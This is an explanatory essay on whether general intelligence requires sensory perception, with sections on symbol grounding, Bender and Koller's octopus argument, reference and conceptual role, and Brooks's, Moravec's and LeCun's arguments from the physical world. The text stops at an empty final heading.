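# Whether general intelligence requires sensory perception

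## What the question asks

Philosophers have long asked whether general intelligence requires sensory perception, and the question has become a practical one in artificial intelligence research. General intelligence is the ability to reason, learn and solve problems across a wide range of subjects, rather than skill at one narrow task. In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2024) traces the dispute to Aristotle, who wrote that "the soul never thinks without an image", and contrasts him with Descartes, who held that the pure intellect thinks independently of the senses. Today the argument is mostly about language models, the programs behind chatbots, which acquire their abilities by predicting text. In March 2023 the NYU Center for Mind, Brain and Consciousness held a debate in New York titled *Do Language Models Need Sensory Grounding for Meaning and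 Understanding?* Yann LeCun, Brenden Lake and Jacob Browning argued that they do, while Chalmers, Ellie Pavlick and Gary Lupyan argued that they do not.

Comparing a theorem prover with a small child helps clarify the question. *NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026) describes a prover of the same name, trained from scratch on ten billion tokens (words and pieces of words) of text about mathematics and code, then on about 258,000 steps from human-written proofs, and finally on its own successful attempts at about 97,000 further statements. The proofs are in Lean, a language in which statements and proofs are both code that a computer checks mechanically (*From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs*, 2026). At each step, NanoProof receives the list of open goals as text and outputs the next command as text. With sixteen tries at each problem, it proves 50.8% of the test problems in MiniF2F,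 a collection from mathematical olympiads and undergraduate courses. Much stronger provers exist, but they are built on large language models with undisclosed training data. NanoProof is a cleaner example because its training data are public and consist entirely of text.

At twelve months, most children look for a toy that they have seen someone hide under a blanket, and at four most can pour water with an adult watching, according to the milestone checklists of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC, 2025). They can count to ten at about five. A four-year-old who goes into a kitchen, finds a cup and fills it therefore does something NanoProof has no means of doing, although she cannot yet count to ten or prove a theorem.

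An automated theorem prover is evidence that some difficult reasoning does not require sensory perception, but it does only one thing, and nobody would call it generally intelligent. A child perceives the world while learning about almost everything, but it does not follow that perception makes her learning so broad.

Standard definitions of intelligence do not settle the question either. Ma and Narayanan (2026) collect five established definitions in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, and none mentions a sense organ. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's, for example, measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Three of the five refer to an environment and three to experience, but the two sides disagree about whether a website or a library of proofs counts as an environment, and whether a page of text counts as experience.

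### What counts as perception

Perception, in ordinary usage, is taking in information about the world through a channel such as vision, hearing or touch. Chalmers identifies three elements in the idea. The first is the input of information from outside through the senses. The second is experience, the rich felt quality of seeing red or hearing a trumpet. The third is a format of representation he calls analog or iconic, which is roughly picture-like in the way that a map, unlike a written description, shares some of a city's layout.

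Human sight normally involves sensory input, conscious experience and a picture-like format, but any of them can be missing. Someone who pictures a beach with her eyes shut has the experience and the picture without the input. Unconscious perception involves input without experience. A digital sensor provides input in a format that is not picture-like.

A text-only model, which is trained and used on text alone, has input, since every prompt reaches it from outside. It arguably has no picture-like representation and no sensory experience. Whether it perceives therefore depends on which strand of perception one means. Chalmers, who argues that thought does not need the senses, chooses the broadest definition, on which any one strand is enough. By that definition, a language model that receives text is sensing. This choice makes his task harder, because the more things count as sensing, the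 weaker the claim that thought requires it, and the harder that claim is to refute.

A multimodal model takes in images, sound or video as well as text, so it has more input than a text-only model, but both have input. Standard image files are digital, just as text is, and adding images leaves it as uncertain as before whether the model has experiences. Anyone who says that only the multimodal model perceives must therefore have another difference in mind, presumably that a photograph of a cup comes from the cup through a lens, whereas a sentence about the cup comes from a person who looked at it and chose the words. Most of the dispute about AI concerns perception in this sense, though people disagree about whether text should count too. Bodily senses, such as the sense of where one's limbs are, count as perception under any definition, so a person who is both deaf and blind still perceives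 a great deal.

### How text and images enter a model

The two kinds of input are much more alike inside a model than outside it. Software first splits a text into tokens, which are whole words, parts of words such as "-ing", or punctuation marks. The model encodes each token as a vector, a long list of numbers. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) describes how the model then estimates the probability of every possible next token, and how training adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that actually comes next more probable in that context. After much training, words that occur in similar contexts have vectors that lie close together.

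A common method for images is to cut them into patches. Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, resized each image to 224 by 224 pixels and cut it into squares of 14 by 14, which makes 16 rows of 16, or 256 patches. With three colour channels, each patch is 14 × 14 × 3 = 588 numbers. In the simplest design, a learned matrix $W$ turns the patch $p$ into a vector $v = Wp$ of the same length as a word's vector, and the patch vectors go into the model in the same sequence as the word vectors.

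Developers can add vision to a finished language model by connecting it to a separately trained vision encoder (a network that turns images into vectors) and training the combination further. Alternatively, they can train a model on text and images together from the start, which is called native multimodal training. A native model may have its own vision encoder or take in image patches directly. Shukor and colleagues trained 457 models and found no inherent advantage in having a separate encoder.

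Even native training can give pictures a secondary role. In *More Than Seeing*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) follow earlier work and score their models' predictions only on text tokens. A model trained this way learns to use pictures to predict words, but it is not trained to predict what the next picture will look like. Predicting pictures is a large part of what people who stress learning from sight have in mind.

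### Grounding and embodiment

Two other words are often used in place of "perception" in this debate, though neither means the same thing. One is "grounding", which is whatever connects a symbol, such as a word, to what it stands for. The symbol grounding problem is the problem of explaining how symbols inside a machine could mean anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five uses of the term "grounding", of which two matter most for perception. Referential grounding connects a representation to the thing it represents, as both the word "Paris" and a map of Paris are connected to the city. Sensorimotor grounding connects a representation to others in the same mind, as the concept of football is connected to representations of the look of a pitch, the sound of a kick and the movement of the leg.

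Sensorimotor grounding requires senses by definition. Whether referential grounding requires them is an open question, and Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that neither images nor a body is necessary or sufficient for it. So even if intelligence requires grounding, it takes a further argument to show that it requires perception. Ma and Narayanan accept that intelligence requires grounding, but they imagine an agent that is grounded without a body. The agent is a language model with files for memory, tools it can write for itself and access to the internet. It sets out to earn money by selling code fixes and learns from the results which methods are profitable.

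Embodiment means having a body, physical or simulated, that acts in a spatial world and senses the results. (Ma and Narayanan use the word more strictly, for spatial presence in the physical world.) Embodiment includes perception, but a system can perceive without a body, as when a model receives video from a fixed security camera. The embodied cognition research programme makes a stronger claim, that the body contributes to thinking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embodied Cognition* (2011) defines cognition as embodied when parts of the body beyond the brain play a significant causal or "physically constitutive" role in it.

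Even sympathetic accounts differ on how far this goes. Newen and Gallagher's *4E Cognition* (2026) gives body and world a crucial role in "many forms of cognition", while according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embodied Cognition*, every version of the view treats embodiment as necessary for cognition. The choice between "causal" and "constitutive" matters a good deal for machines. If the body only causes intelligence, something else might cause it too, but nothing can replace the body if it is part of what thinking consists in.

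### Four meanings of "necessary"

People who say that perception is necessary for general intelligence may be making any of four claims:

- The thought claim: nothing can think at all unless it can sense, or once could.
- The learning claim: no system can come to be generally intelligent by learning unless it senses.
- The cost claim: a system could learn general intelligence without sensing, but more slowly, or with more data and computation.
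- The definition claim: perceiving is part of what "general intelligence" means.

The thought claim is universal, so one possible counterexample refutes it, even if nobody has built one. This is why philosophers test it on imagined beings such as Chalmers's pure thinkers, which can think but have never been able to sense. Chalmers words the claim as requiring that a thinker has had the capacity to sense, so a person who loses her senses and goes on thinking is not a counterexample. Experiments on AI systems are only weak evidence about the claim, because a model that solves hard problems from text counts against it only for someone who already accepts that the model thinks and that text input is not a sense.

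The learning claim allows for a thinker that has never sensed anything, provided it did not have to learn. Chalmers mentions a kind of case, discussed by Peter Unger in 1966, in which a being comes into existence as the inner duplicate of a thinker who has lost her senses. If the duplicate can think, the thought claim (as a claim about past sensing) is false, but the learning claim is unaffected. Evidence on the learning claim comes from actual learners, both people who grew up without a sense and models that learned from text alone. One text-only system that learned to reason well across many subjects would refute the claim, at least for those who do not count text as a sense, but a failure proves little because a larger model or better text might have succeeded.

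The cost claim is about quantities, so experiments are the best way to test it. The ideal experiment would train two models that differ only in the images they receive. Wu and colleagues come close by training pairs of models at six sizes. In one model of each pair, they replace every image vector with a fixed vector that has no content, and they keep the text, data order and training length the same. Adding a vision encoder to a finished language model is a weaker test, because the model has already done most of its learning before it receives any images.

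A method can also be so inefficient that it is impossible in practice. Ma and Narayanan hold that a system without a body could in theory acquire physical intuition, such as a sense of how things fall, from images and recordings. But they concede that this would be extremely inefficient and that bodily experience "may be the only tractable way". An engineer with a budget would conclude that bodily experience is necessary, while a philosopher would conclude that it isn't, because the alternative is possible in theory.

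No experiment can settle the definition claim, though one can argue about which abilities a definition should cover and for what purpose. If general intelligence includes finding a cup and pouring from it, a text-only system lacks general intelligence by definition, however well it reasons. Ma and Narayanan define intelligence by four properties (motivation, prediction, a grasp of causes, and learning from experience) and conclude that an agent in a digital environment needs no physical intuition, but they acknowledge that other definitions could lead to different conclusions. The choice of definition also affects whether general intelligence can be said to exist already. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue that it does in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* Writing about their article, Erika Johnson of UC San Diego notes that Alan Turing's 1950 test used only text conversation,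 which requires no perception beyond reading.

If the thought claim is true, so is the learning claim. Few other inferences between the claims hold, but many arguments treat support for one as support for another. Babies learn a great deal very quickly by looking and touching, which supports the cost claim but falls far short of showing that a text-only system can never catch up. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake. A pure thinker may be conceivable, but that is no evidence that predicting text can produce one.

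### Humans and other thinkers

Any of these claims may be about human beings or about every possible thinker. Chalmers calls these two versions of the thought claim the human thesis and the unrestricted thesis. He notes that Aristotle and Aquinas accepted the human thesis but rejected the unrestricted one, since they believed that angels think without senses. Chalmers thinks a human born without any working senses, including bodily ones, would very likely never become able to think. But he also rejects the unrestricted thesis, which is the only one of the two that applies to AI.

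The human case may not carry over to machines, because a baby can get information only through her senses. Even words have to reach her through her ears, eyes or skin. Without those senses she would get no language either, so if she failed to think, we could not tell whether she lacked sights and sounds in particular or information in general. A language model gets its text without any sense organ. Ma and Narayanan make a related point about bodies. Every intelligent agent so far has been a living organism, they note, but this does not show that intelligence requires one.

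Evidence from humans is still relevant, because humans are the only undisputed example of general intelligence and language models learn from text written overwhelmingly by people who could see, hear and touch what they wrote about. A text-only model that reasoned well about everything would show that it needed no senses of its own, but not that it could have learned to reason that well if nobody had ever had senses.

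## The argument that symbols get their meaning from the senses

The oldest argument that intelligence requires perception is about meaning. Someone who thinks that horses are fast must have something in mind that is about horses, and on this view it can only have come from the senses. A system that has never sensed anything might use the word "horse" skillfully, but it would have no thoughts about horses, so its use of the word would not be reasoning.

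### From Aquinas to perceptual symbols

Aquinas held that "there's nothing in the intellect that wasn't previously in the senses" (quoted in Chalmers 2023, *do language models require sensory grounding for meaning and understanding?*). Hume held that every simple idea first comes from a simple impression, his term for what people perceive and feel. Someone can imagine a golden mountain without having seen one, but only by combining gold and a mountain, both of which she has seen. For Aquinas and Hume, the senses only have to supply the material at some point, whereas Aristotle's remark about images requires something sense-like in the thinking itself. In the 1700s, Diderot and Condillac held what Chalmers calls "sensism", the view that there is no cognition without sensation.

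The best-known modern version comes from the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou and the philosopher Jesse Prinz. Barsalou published his theory of "perceptual symbol systems" in 1999. In their view, a concept is partly a re-enacted perception. When someone thinks of a horse, her brain partly returns to the states it was in when she saw, heard or rode one.

Abstract words are the obvious difficulty for this theory, and people use them constantly. Trott's *Humans, LLMs, and the symbol grounding problem (pt. 2)* cites an estimate by Gary Lupyan and Bodo Winter that a five-word remark has a 73% chance of including a word as abstract as "idea". Defenders of the theory answer that people understand abstract matters through metaphors drawn from bodily experience. For example, people treat time as space when they say that Christmas is approaching. Trott finds this answer promising but doubts that it covers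 words such as "fun" and "chance".

Laboratory evidence gives the empiricists some support even for negation, which looks like a purely logical matter. *Consensus Paper* (Banks, Borghi and colleagues, 2023) reviews experiments in which the brain's motor areas for the hand respond less when people read that someone is not doing something with the hand than when they read that someone is. Reading a negation also seems to engage the mechanisms that hold back a movement. But Banks and colleagues also count language and social interaction among the sources of abstract concepts, and activity in a motor area does not prove that comprehension depends on it. Trott concludes that there is considerable evidence that people re-enact perceptions when they understand language, but much less evidence that they have to.

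Chalmers thinks the research supports a weaker thesis, that some concepts, such as red, have sensory parts. He also notes that even Barsalou allows that AI systems might have concepts with no sensory parts. Studies of human brains therefore cannot settle whether a machine needs senses. Answering that question takes an argument about symbols in general, and the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad made one.

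### The learner with only a dictionary

Many AI programs of the 1980s followed explicit rules for rearranging symbols by their shapes, regardless of what the symbols stood for. Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, asked how a symbol in such a program could mean anything to the program itself. The words in a book have meaning because readers interpret them, and he thought the same was true of a program's symbols. He was building on John Searle's 1980 "Chinese room" thought experiment, in which a man who knows no Chinese follows written rules to produce replies that pass for a Chinese speaker's, without understanding them.

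Harnad's own illustration has an easier and a harder version. In the easier one, you must learn Chinese as a second language using only a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. Each string of characters you look up leads only to more strings of characters. Harnad thought this difficult but not hopeless, because people who decipher ancient languages manage something like it. They can do so because they already have a first language and know a good deal about the world.

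In the harder version, you must learn Chinese as your first language from the same dictionary. You have no other words to translate into and no experience to match the definitions against. Harnad thought this was impossible, and he added in a footnote that having the entire body of Chinese literature, including computer programs, would not help. Learning from all that text would be very similar to how a language model learns.

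Harnad's solution was to tie a basic set of words to the senses, in three stages. The learner first forms "iconic representations", internal copies of what reaches the senses, such as the shapes that horses cast on the retina. These let her judge how alike two animals look. By trial and error, she then extracts from them the features that reliably separate horses from mules and donkeys, and attaches the name "horse" to whatever has those features. Harnad suggested a neural network for this job. Finally, she can combine names to define new ones, though a definition can give a word meaning only if the words in it already have meaning. If "horse" and "stripes" both have a sensory basis, then "a zebra is a horse with stripes" gives "zebra" one too, and she could recognise a zebra the first time she saw one.

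*Language Writ Large* (Harnad, 2024) estimates how many words a learner must already know to learn the rest of a dictionary from its definitions. Harnad and his co-workers treated a dictionary as a network, with an arrow from each defining word to the word it helps to define. Some arrows form circles, because words define one another, so the learner must already know at least one word in every circle. No circles then remain among the other words, and she can learn them in an order in which each definition uses only words she already knows. The smallest such starting set, which mathematicians call a minimum feedback vertex set, had about 1,000 words, counting only nouns, verbs and adjectives. Many different sets of that size would work.

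The senses therefore contribute far less to meaning than Aquinas supposed. They must ground about a thousand words, and definitions can supply the meanings of the rest, including "justice" and "idea". But a text-only model has no senses to ground even those thousand. Harnad calls its words parasitic on the grounding of the people who wrote its training text, just as a dictionary's words are parasitic on the grounding of its compilers.

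The problem may not apply to language models, which are neural networks. Harnad aimed it at rule-following symbol systems, and in 1990 he wrote that a neural network escapes it as long as the network is not meant to be a symbol system. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that a model that learns from text alone still faces a version of the problem. Such a model computes with vectors instead of symbols, but it learned those vectors from text, so one can still ask how they get their meaning, as Harnad asked about symbols. They call this the vector grounding problem.

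The easier version of the dictionary puzzle has turned out to be less difficult than it looked. *Meaning without reference in large language models* (Piantadosi and Hill, 2022) cites work in which researchers aligned the words of two languages well enough to translate between them, using the pattern of relations among the words and no prior information about which ones correspond. This does not solve the harder version, because the method only matches symbols with other symbols.

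### The octopus

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller adapted the argument to language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020; NLU is short for natural language understanding). They define form as anything observable in language, such as marks on a page. They define meaning as a relation $M \subseteq E \times I$ made up of pairs $(e, i)$, where $e$ is an expression and $i$ is a communicative intent that a speaker can use $e$ to convey. Understanding an expression means getting from $e$ to $i$. Intents concern things outside language, such as a window that someone wants open. A model that learns only by predicting text receives many examples of $e$ and none of $i$, so Bender and Koller conclude that it cannot learn the relation between them.

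In their illustration, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater telegraph cable. An extremely intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at statistics and eventually learns to predict how B will answer almost anything A sends. Then it cuts the cable and answers in B's place.

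The octopus can handle small talk, because its replies only have to be coherent. Next, A invents a coconut catapult, sends B instructions for building one, and asks how it went. The octopus does not know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, so it cannot build the catapult. It replies "Cool idea, great job!", which B used to say on similar occasions. A may well be satisfied, but only because she reads a meaning into the words. Finally, a bear attacks A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon out of them. Bender and Koller say the octopus must fail at this task, because it requires matching words accurately with things in the world.

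The octopus may not need to match words to objects, because A is holding the sticks and can see the bear, so she does the matching herself. It receives her request as text and replies in text. She needs a plan from it, and to provide one it would have to know that sticks are stiff, that rope can bind them together and that a bear is strong. Two islanders chatting might never mention such things, but a language model learns from vastly more text than the octopus overhears. Bender and Koller reply that the amount makes no difference, because people keep finding new things to say and the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. That is true of a learner that can only memorise, but their octopus can also generalise, since it notices which words occur in similar contexts and treats them as more or less interchangeable.

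Bender and Koller also tried the bear example on GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019. One of its continuations recommended punching the bear with a stick and running to the store. They also prompted it five times with "Three plus five equals", and it never produced eight. They believed that no model trained only on text could do even this sum. Two years later, Piantadosi and Hill cited language models that solved complex quantitative problems, so the prediction about arithmetic was wrong.

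Bender and Koller make a concession in the same paper that matters more for the question of perception. They imagine a model that has read all the Java code on GitHub but has never seen what any program does when it runs. They argue that this model could not work out a program's output, because the code alone does not include that information. Colleagues pointed out that the code on GitHub includes unit tests, which state the output a piece of code should give for a certain input. Bender and Koller agreed that a learner equipped to interpret these tests would have partial grounding. They also accept that intents can be about "abstract worlds" such as bank accounts and file systems.

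If the octopus argument works, it shows that a learner needs something besides raw text. For code and mathematics, that can be a test result or a proof checker, neither of which requires a camera or a microphone. NanoProof, the theorem prover that trained partly on its own successful proofs, had this kind of help without having any senses.

### The argument in premises

Chalmers condenses what Harnad, Bender, Koller and others have in common into an argument with two premises:

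1. Language models lack sensory capacities.
2. Genuine thought requires sensory capacities.
3. So language models lack genuine thought.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. The first is false under Chalmers's broad definition of sensing, and it looks doubtful for multimodal models even under narrower ones. Harnad's standard is stricter. It requires a robot that could pass for a person both in what it says about things and in what it does with them. A chatbot that accepts photographs falls far short of that.

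Chalmers rejects the second premise because he thinks thinkers without senses are possible. One can also doubt the premise without claiming that much, by questioning the reasoning behind it, which seems to run as follows. To think about horses, a thinker must have a symbol that means horse. To mean horse, the symbol must refer to horses. To refer to horses, it must be connected to them through the thinker's own senses. Critics have attacked the last two steps, and researchers in the field have long disagreed about the conclusion. *Agentic Large Language Models*, an overview from 2026, reports a 2022 survey in which about half of natural language processing researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

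### Reference inherited from other speakers

People constantly refer to things they have never perceived. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) imagine that ants crawling through sand happen to trace the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", while Luke, who is taking a logic class, texts the same sentence. The ants have not said anything, but Luke has said something false about Peano, since Gödel proved the theorem. Luke refers to Peano even though he never met him and his only substantive belief about him is wrong.

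Luke's word refers to Peano because he took the name from people who had it from others, in a chain that goes back to Peano himself. Mandelkern and Linzen draw on externalism, the view of Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam that what a word refers to can depend on facts outside the speaker's head, including how experts use the word. Someone who cannot tell an elm from a beech still refers to elms when she says "elm", because she means whatever tree the experts call by that name.

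The text that a language model learns from has this kind of history too. It consists of words that people used to refer to things, and that connection exists whether or not the model can trace it. Mandelkern and Linzen claim that a lack of experience does not prevent a model's words from referring, and that the question is whether the model belongs to a community of speakers. They do not claim to have proved that its words refer. Chalmers agrees that a thinker whose only input was language could come to think about Barack Obama from sentences about him, much as newspaper readers do, although it would grasp "red" only partially.

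Harnad could accept everything in the story about Luke. Luke already knew what "proved" means and had grown up seeing and touching things, so he had a base to which he could add a new name. Harnad thinks a model lacks that base. Mandelkern and Linzen also imagine Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the outside is a screen that shows text and lets him reply. Somehow he learns to use it competently, and one day he writes "Get me out of here!" Most people would say that Izzy has joined the community of speakers and that his words refer.

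That seems right, but Izzy's competence is an assumption of the story. The story supports the view that someone who had mastered language this way would refer to things, and it gives no evidence that anyone could master it this way. Izzy also presumably sees the screen, even if text is all he ever sees.

The main rejoinder to Mandelkern and Linzen concerns intentions rather than the senses. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that a speaker borrows a word's reference only by intending to use the word as others do, a condition that goes back to Kripke, and that models have no such intentions. Mandelkern and Linzen had already granted that some intention of this kind may be necessary, but they think it could be as slight and implicit as a small child's, and they leave open whether a model can have one. If this is the source of the disagreement, the question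 is what it takes to intend something, and giving a model sensory input would not resolve it.

### Meaning without reference

Piantadosi and Hill argue against the earlier step, from meaning to reference. Many expressions have a meaning but refer to nothing, such as "perpetual motion machine" or "aphid-sized accordion". Even for ordinary objects, reference seems to explain little. Most people picture a postage stamp as a small piece of printed paper, but a country could make its stamps of clear glass, or track them entirely online, and they would still be stamps. Something is a stamp because you pay for it and attach it to a letter to have the letter delivered. The meaning of "stamp" therefore lies mostly in how the concept relates to payment, letters and delivery, which philosophers call its conceptual role.

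If meaning is conceptual role, a model may well be able to learn it from text. People's concepts shape what they write, so the relations among words partly reflect the relations among concepts. Piantadosi and Hill compare this to inferring a theory of gravity from measurements of the moon's movement, which is possible because gravity produces that movement. They add that determining what a model means requires examining how its internal states relate to one another, because its training data can't show this.

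Putnam's Twin Earth thought experiment, which Mandelkern and Linzen retell, exposes a weakness in Piantadosi and Hill's view. Twin Earth is just like Earth except that the liquid in its rivers and taps is a different chemical, XYZ. Before anyone knew any chemistry, people on both planets would have made the same inferences with the word "water", yet the word referred to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth. So a concept's role, or at least the part inside the head, does not determine what the concept is about. Piantadosi and Hill can accept this because they treat reference as one optional part of a word's role, important for some words and irrelevant for others. They also accept that a model with senses and an ability to act might have richer and more human concepts. But they reject the idea that a concept without a sensory part is empty. People had a meaningful concept of water before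 they learned what it was made of, and the discovery enriched that concept.

Bender and Koller would say that this changes the subject, since they define meaning as a link between language and something outside it. On that definition, no relations among words, however rich, could amount to meaning. But the definition is a choice, and Piantadosi and Hill object, with some justification, that Bender and Koller assume reference is the key to meaning without arguing for it.

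### Grounding at second hand

Coelho Mollo and Millière agree with Harnad that reference is what matters, but they argue that some language models achieve it because of how developers train them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the answers of a model that has already learned to predict text, and further training makes highly rated answers more likely. The raters favour answers that are true, among other things, so facts about the world influence which internal states survive the training. The world therefore has a causal effect on the model through other people's senses. Coelho Mollo and Millière do not claim that such a model understands anything.

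A less generous description of the same situation is that models never solve the grounding problem but get round it. Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, compare how a person and a model arrive at claims about the world. For a person in situation $h$, let $P_{\text{human}}(h)$ be the set of claims that she could ideally draw from reliable written sources. Let $P_{\text{AI}}(h)$ be the set of claims that a reader would take from the model's answer. The model succeeds when

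$$P_{\text{AI}}(h) \subseteq P_{\text{human}}(h),$$

and anything outside the human set is a hallucination. The person in their diagram also has an arrow leading directly to the world, labelled experience, and the model does not. If she is unsure what colour snow is, she can go and look. The model can only draw on what people who looked have written, so on this account its apparent grasp of meaning derives from theirs.

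This is hard to dispute as a description of where a text-only model's information comes from. It is weaker as an argument about what such a model can do, because the dependence on people is built into the measure of success. Suppose a model works out a consequence of known facts that nobody had noticed. An ideal human reader could have drawn the same consequence, so it falls within $P_{\text{human}}(h)$. The formula therefore counts it as human content, as it would a copied sentence, and cannot distinguish a system that reasons from one that repeats.

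Harnad, Mandelkern and Linzen, and Floridi and colleagues agree that a model's words get their connection to the world from people who could perceive it. They disagree about whether this indirect connection is enough to give the words meaning. Researchers can study how well a system reasons with such words without resolving that disagreement.

### Whether missing meaning would show in performance

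The argument from meaning bears on general intelligence only if a system whose symbols meant nothing to it would also be worse at solving problems. Searle never claimed that it would be, and the point of his Chinese room story is that the man inside gives perfect answers without understanding them.

In a 1990 footnote, Harnad wrote that grounding is a problem for people who want to model the mind, not for AI in general. If symbols alone could produce all the performance that AI researchers wanted, there would be "no reason whatsoever" to require that the symbols have meaning of their own. He thought grounding might well improve performance, especially in robotics and machine vision. In 2024 he admitted that he was surprised by what ChatGPT could do but still denied that it understood anything, which is consistent with his 1990 position because that position allowed for performance without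 meaning.

Bender and Koller go further, saying that a system trained only on form "would fail a sufficiently sensitive test", because sensible answers depend on connecting words with the world. Their position is the most useful of the three for a question about intelligence, since evidence can count against it, and on arithmetic it has. A defender who replies that the tests were not sensitive enough should name one that is. Bender and Koller's examples hold up best when the system itself has to pick out a physical thing, because a system that cannot connect a word with the thing it refers to will then fail the task. The octopus could not find a coconut in a pile of objects. In another example, a model has learned from text and from photographs but never from the two together, so it cannot answer a question about how many dogs in a picture are jumping.

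Formal proofs are at the other extreme. If the proof checker Lean accepts every step of a proof, the theorem follows from its assumptions whether or not "prime" meant anything to the system that wrote the proof. Meaning could still affect how easily the system finds a proof, since a mathematician who understands what a prime is has a better idea of what to try next. But that bears only on the claim that intelligence is harder to achieve without senses.

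In his 2023 debate slides, Chalmers distinguishes behaving as if one understands from having the experience of understanding. He thinks that language models may already behave this way without the experience, and that whether they *really* understand becomes at some point a question about words. If intelligence means problem-solving, the behaviour is what matters. An argument from the senses would then have to show that models without senses fail at some problems. The most plausible candidates are problems about how physical things move, break and fit together, because writers may leave out what any reader could see.

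## The argument that intelligence is learned from the physical world

People learn how things behave by watching the world and moving around in it, and their reasoning may build on what they learn that way. If it does, a system trained only on text lacks something it needs to become generally intelligent, and this should show in what it can do. This argument doesn't depend on any view of how words get their meaning.

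### What evolution spent its time on

The roboticist Rodney Brooks made an early version of this argument in two essays, *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990) and *Intelligence without Representation* (1991). By his dates, single-celled life appeared about 3.5 billion years ago, the first vertebrates about 550 million years ago, humans in roughly their present form 2.5 million years ago, and writing less than 5,000 years ago. Nearly all of evolutionary history therefore went into developing creatures that could sense their surroundings and react to them. Brooks inferred that sensing and reacting are the hard part, and that language and reasoning must be fairly simple once a creature can do both. He wanted AI researchers to begin with simple but complete creatures and add abilities in layers. He built walking robots that moved like insects (Paolo, Gonzalez-Billandon and Kégl, *Position: A Call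 for Embodied AI*, 2024).

Another roboticist, Hans Moravec, had made a related observation in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. Computers could already match adults at checkers and on intelligence tests, but it was difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. This is now called Moravec's paradox. Moravec explained it by evolution too. He thought the parts of the brain that handle sensing and movement embody about a billion years of experience, whereas abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old.

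However, the time an ability took to evolve is a poor measure of its difficulty. Natural selection favours whatever helps an animal survive and reproduce, and the ability to prove theorems would have done little to help early animals do either. Moravec's paradox also fits badly with Brooks's conclusion that reasoning depends on sensing. If it did, machines that can barely see should reason badly, but the machines in Moravec's examples reasoned well. The paradox is good evidence that perception is hard to build, but not that reasoning needs it. Brooks could answer that checkers is a narrow game, and that reasoning about everyday life requires common sense, which comes from living in the world. That answer was strong against the programs of 1990, which each did one thing, but it is weaker against language models, which respond to questions on almost any subject.

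### How much data a four-year-old gets

Yann LeCun bases his argument on what a child learns in a few years. LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, left Meta after twelve years to develop an alternative to language models (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). In an April 2026 lecture at Brown, he said "AI sucks" and asked why it can pass the bar exam and win at the International Mathematical Olympiad but cannot clear a dinner table or learn to drive in 20 hours like a 17-year-old (Brown University, 2026, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*).

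Part of his answer is a calculation. LeCun (2026), in *World Models*, the slides for that lecture, assumes that developers train a large language model on 30 trillion tokens, each stored in 3 bytes:

$$3 \times 10^{13} \times 3 \text{ bytes} = 9 \times 10^{13} \text{ bytes} = 90 \text{ terabytes}$$

A person reading nine hours a day at 250 words a minute would need about 400,000 years to get through it. A four-year-old, meanwhile, has been awake for about 16,000 hours. Her two optic nerves have about two million fibres between them, and LeCun assumes that each carries about one byte a second:

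$$16{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \text{ s} \times 2 \times 10^{6} \text{ bytes/s} \approx 1.15 \times 10^{14} \text{ bytes} = 115 \text{ terabytes}$$

LeCun sometimes uses a lower figure of 20 trillion tokens, which reduces the text to 60 terabytes. According to a report in Chinese, *Yann LeCun: AI Trained Only on Text Can Never Reach Human-Level Intelligence* (Yang, 2026), he concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

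The multiplication is correct, but it does not support the conclusion. The child receives about a quarter more data than the model by one token count and nearly twice as much by the other, so the amounts are broadly similar. If the amount of data explained what a four-year-old can do, a language model should be able to do most of it. The explanation has to be that the child receives a different kind of data, which counting bytes cannot establish.

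Much of what she sees is also repetitive. Her two eyes look at nearly the same scene, and most of what is in front of her was there a second ago. If nine tenths of the stream only repeated the rest, about 12 terabytes would be new, far less than the text, even allowing for some repetition in the text. In LeCun's defence, his estimate starts at the optic nerve, after the retina has condensed the output of over a hundred million light-sensitive cells in each eye into about a million fibres. Repetition is also useful to a learner that works by prediction, because it could predict nothing in a stream where nothing resembled anything else.

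Bytes are harder to defend as a measure of what someone learns. On LeCun's figures, a book of 100,000 words comes to about 450 kilobytes, which a child takes in through her eyes in less than a quarter of a second. But a book teaches more than a quarter of a second of looking at a kitchen. Its author may have spent years watching, measuring and throwing out mistakes, and the text contains the results. A language model's training data contain the conclusions of many such people, some of whom used telescopes and microscopes, while the child has only what she has seen herself.

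Tan and Jaiswal (2023), in *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment*, see the same distillation as a loss. They point out that a sentence is one person's interpretation of a scene, and the reader receives the interpretation without the scene. "A room with toys on the floor" suggests a mess, but whether the room is messy, and how messy, depends on who is looking. So text contains more knowledge per byte than vision does, but the writer has already chosen which knowledge to include.

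LeCun's argument is also in tension with the evolutionary one. Before they are a year old, infants show that they expect hidden objects to go on existing. Brooks and Moravec would credit evolution with much of this head start, and if they are right, that part did not come from the 115 terabytes of visual data. The visual data also can't be indispensable, since children born blind receive none of it and still grow up generally intelligent. At most, then, the calculation supports the claim that some things may be quicker to learn by sight than from text.

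### Predicting words and predicting pictures

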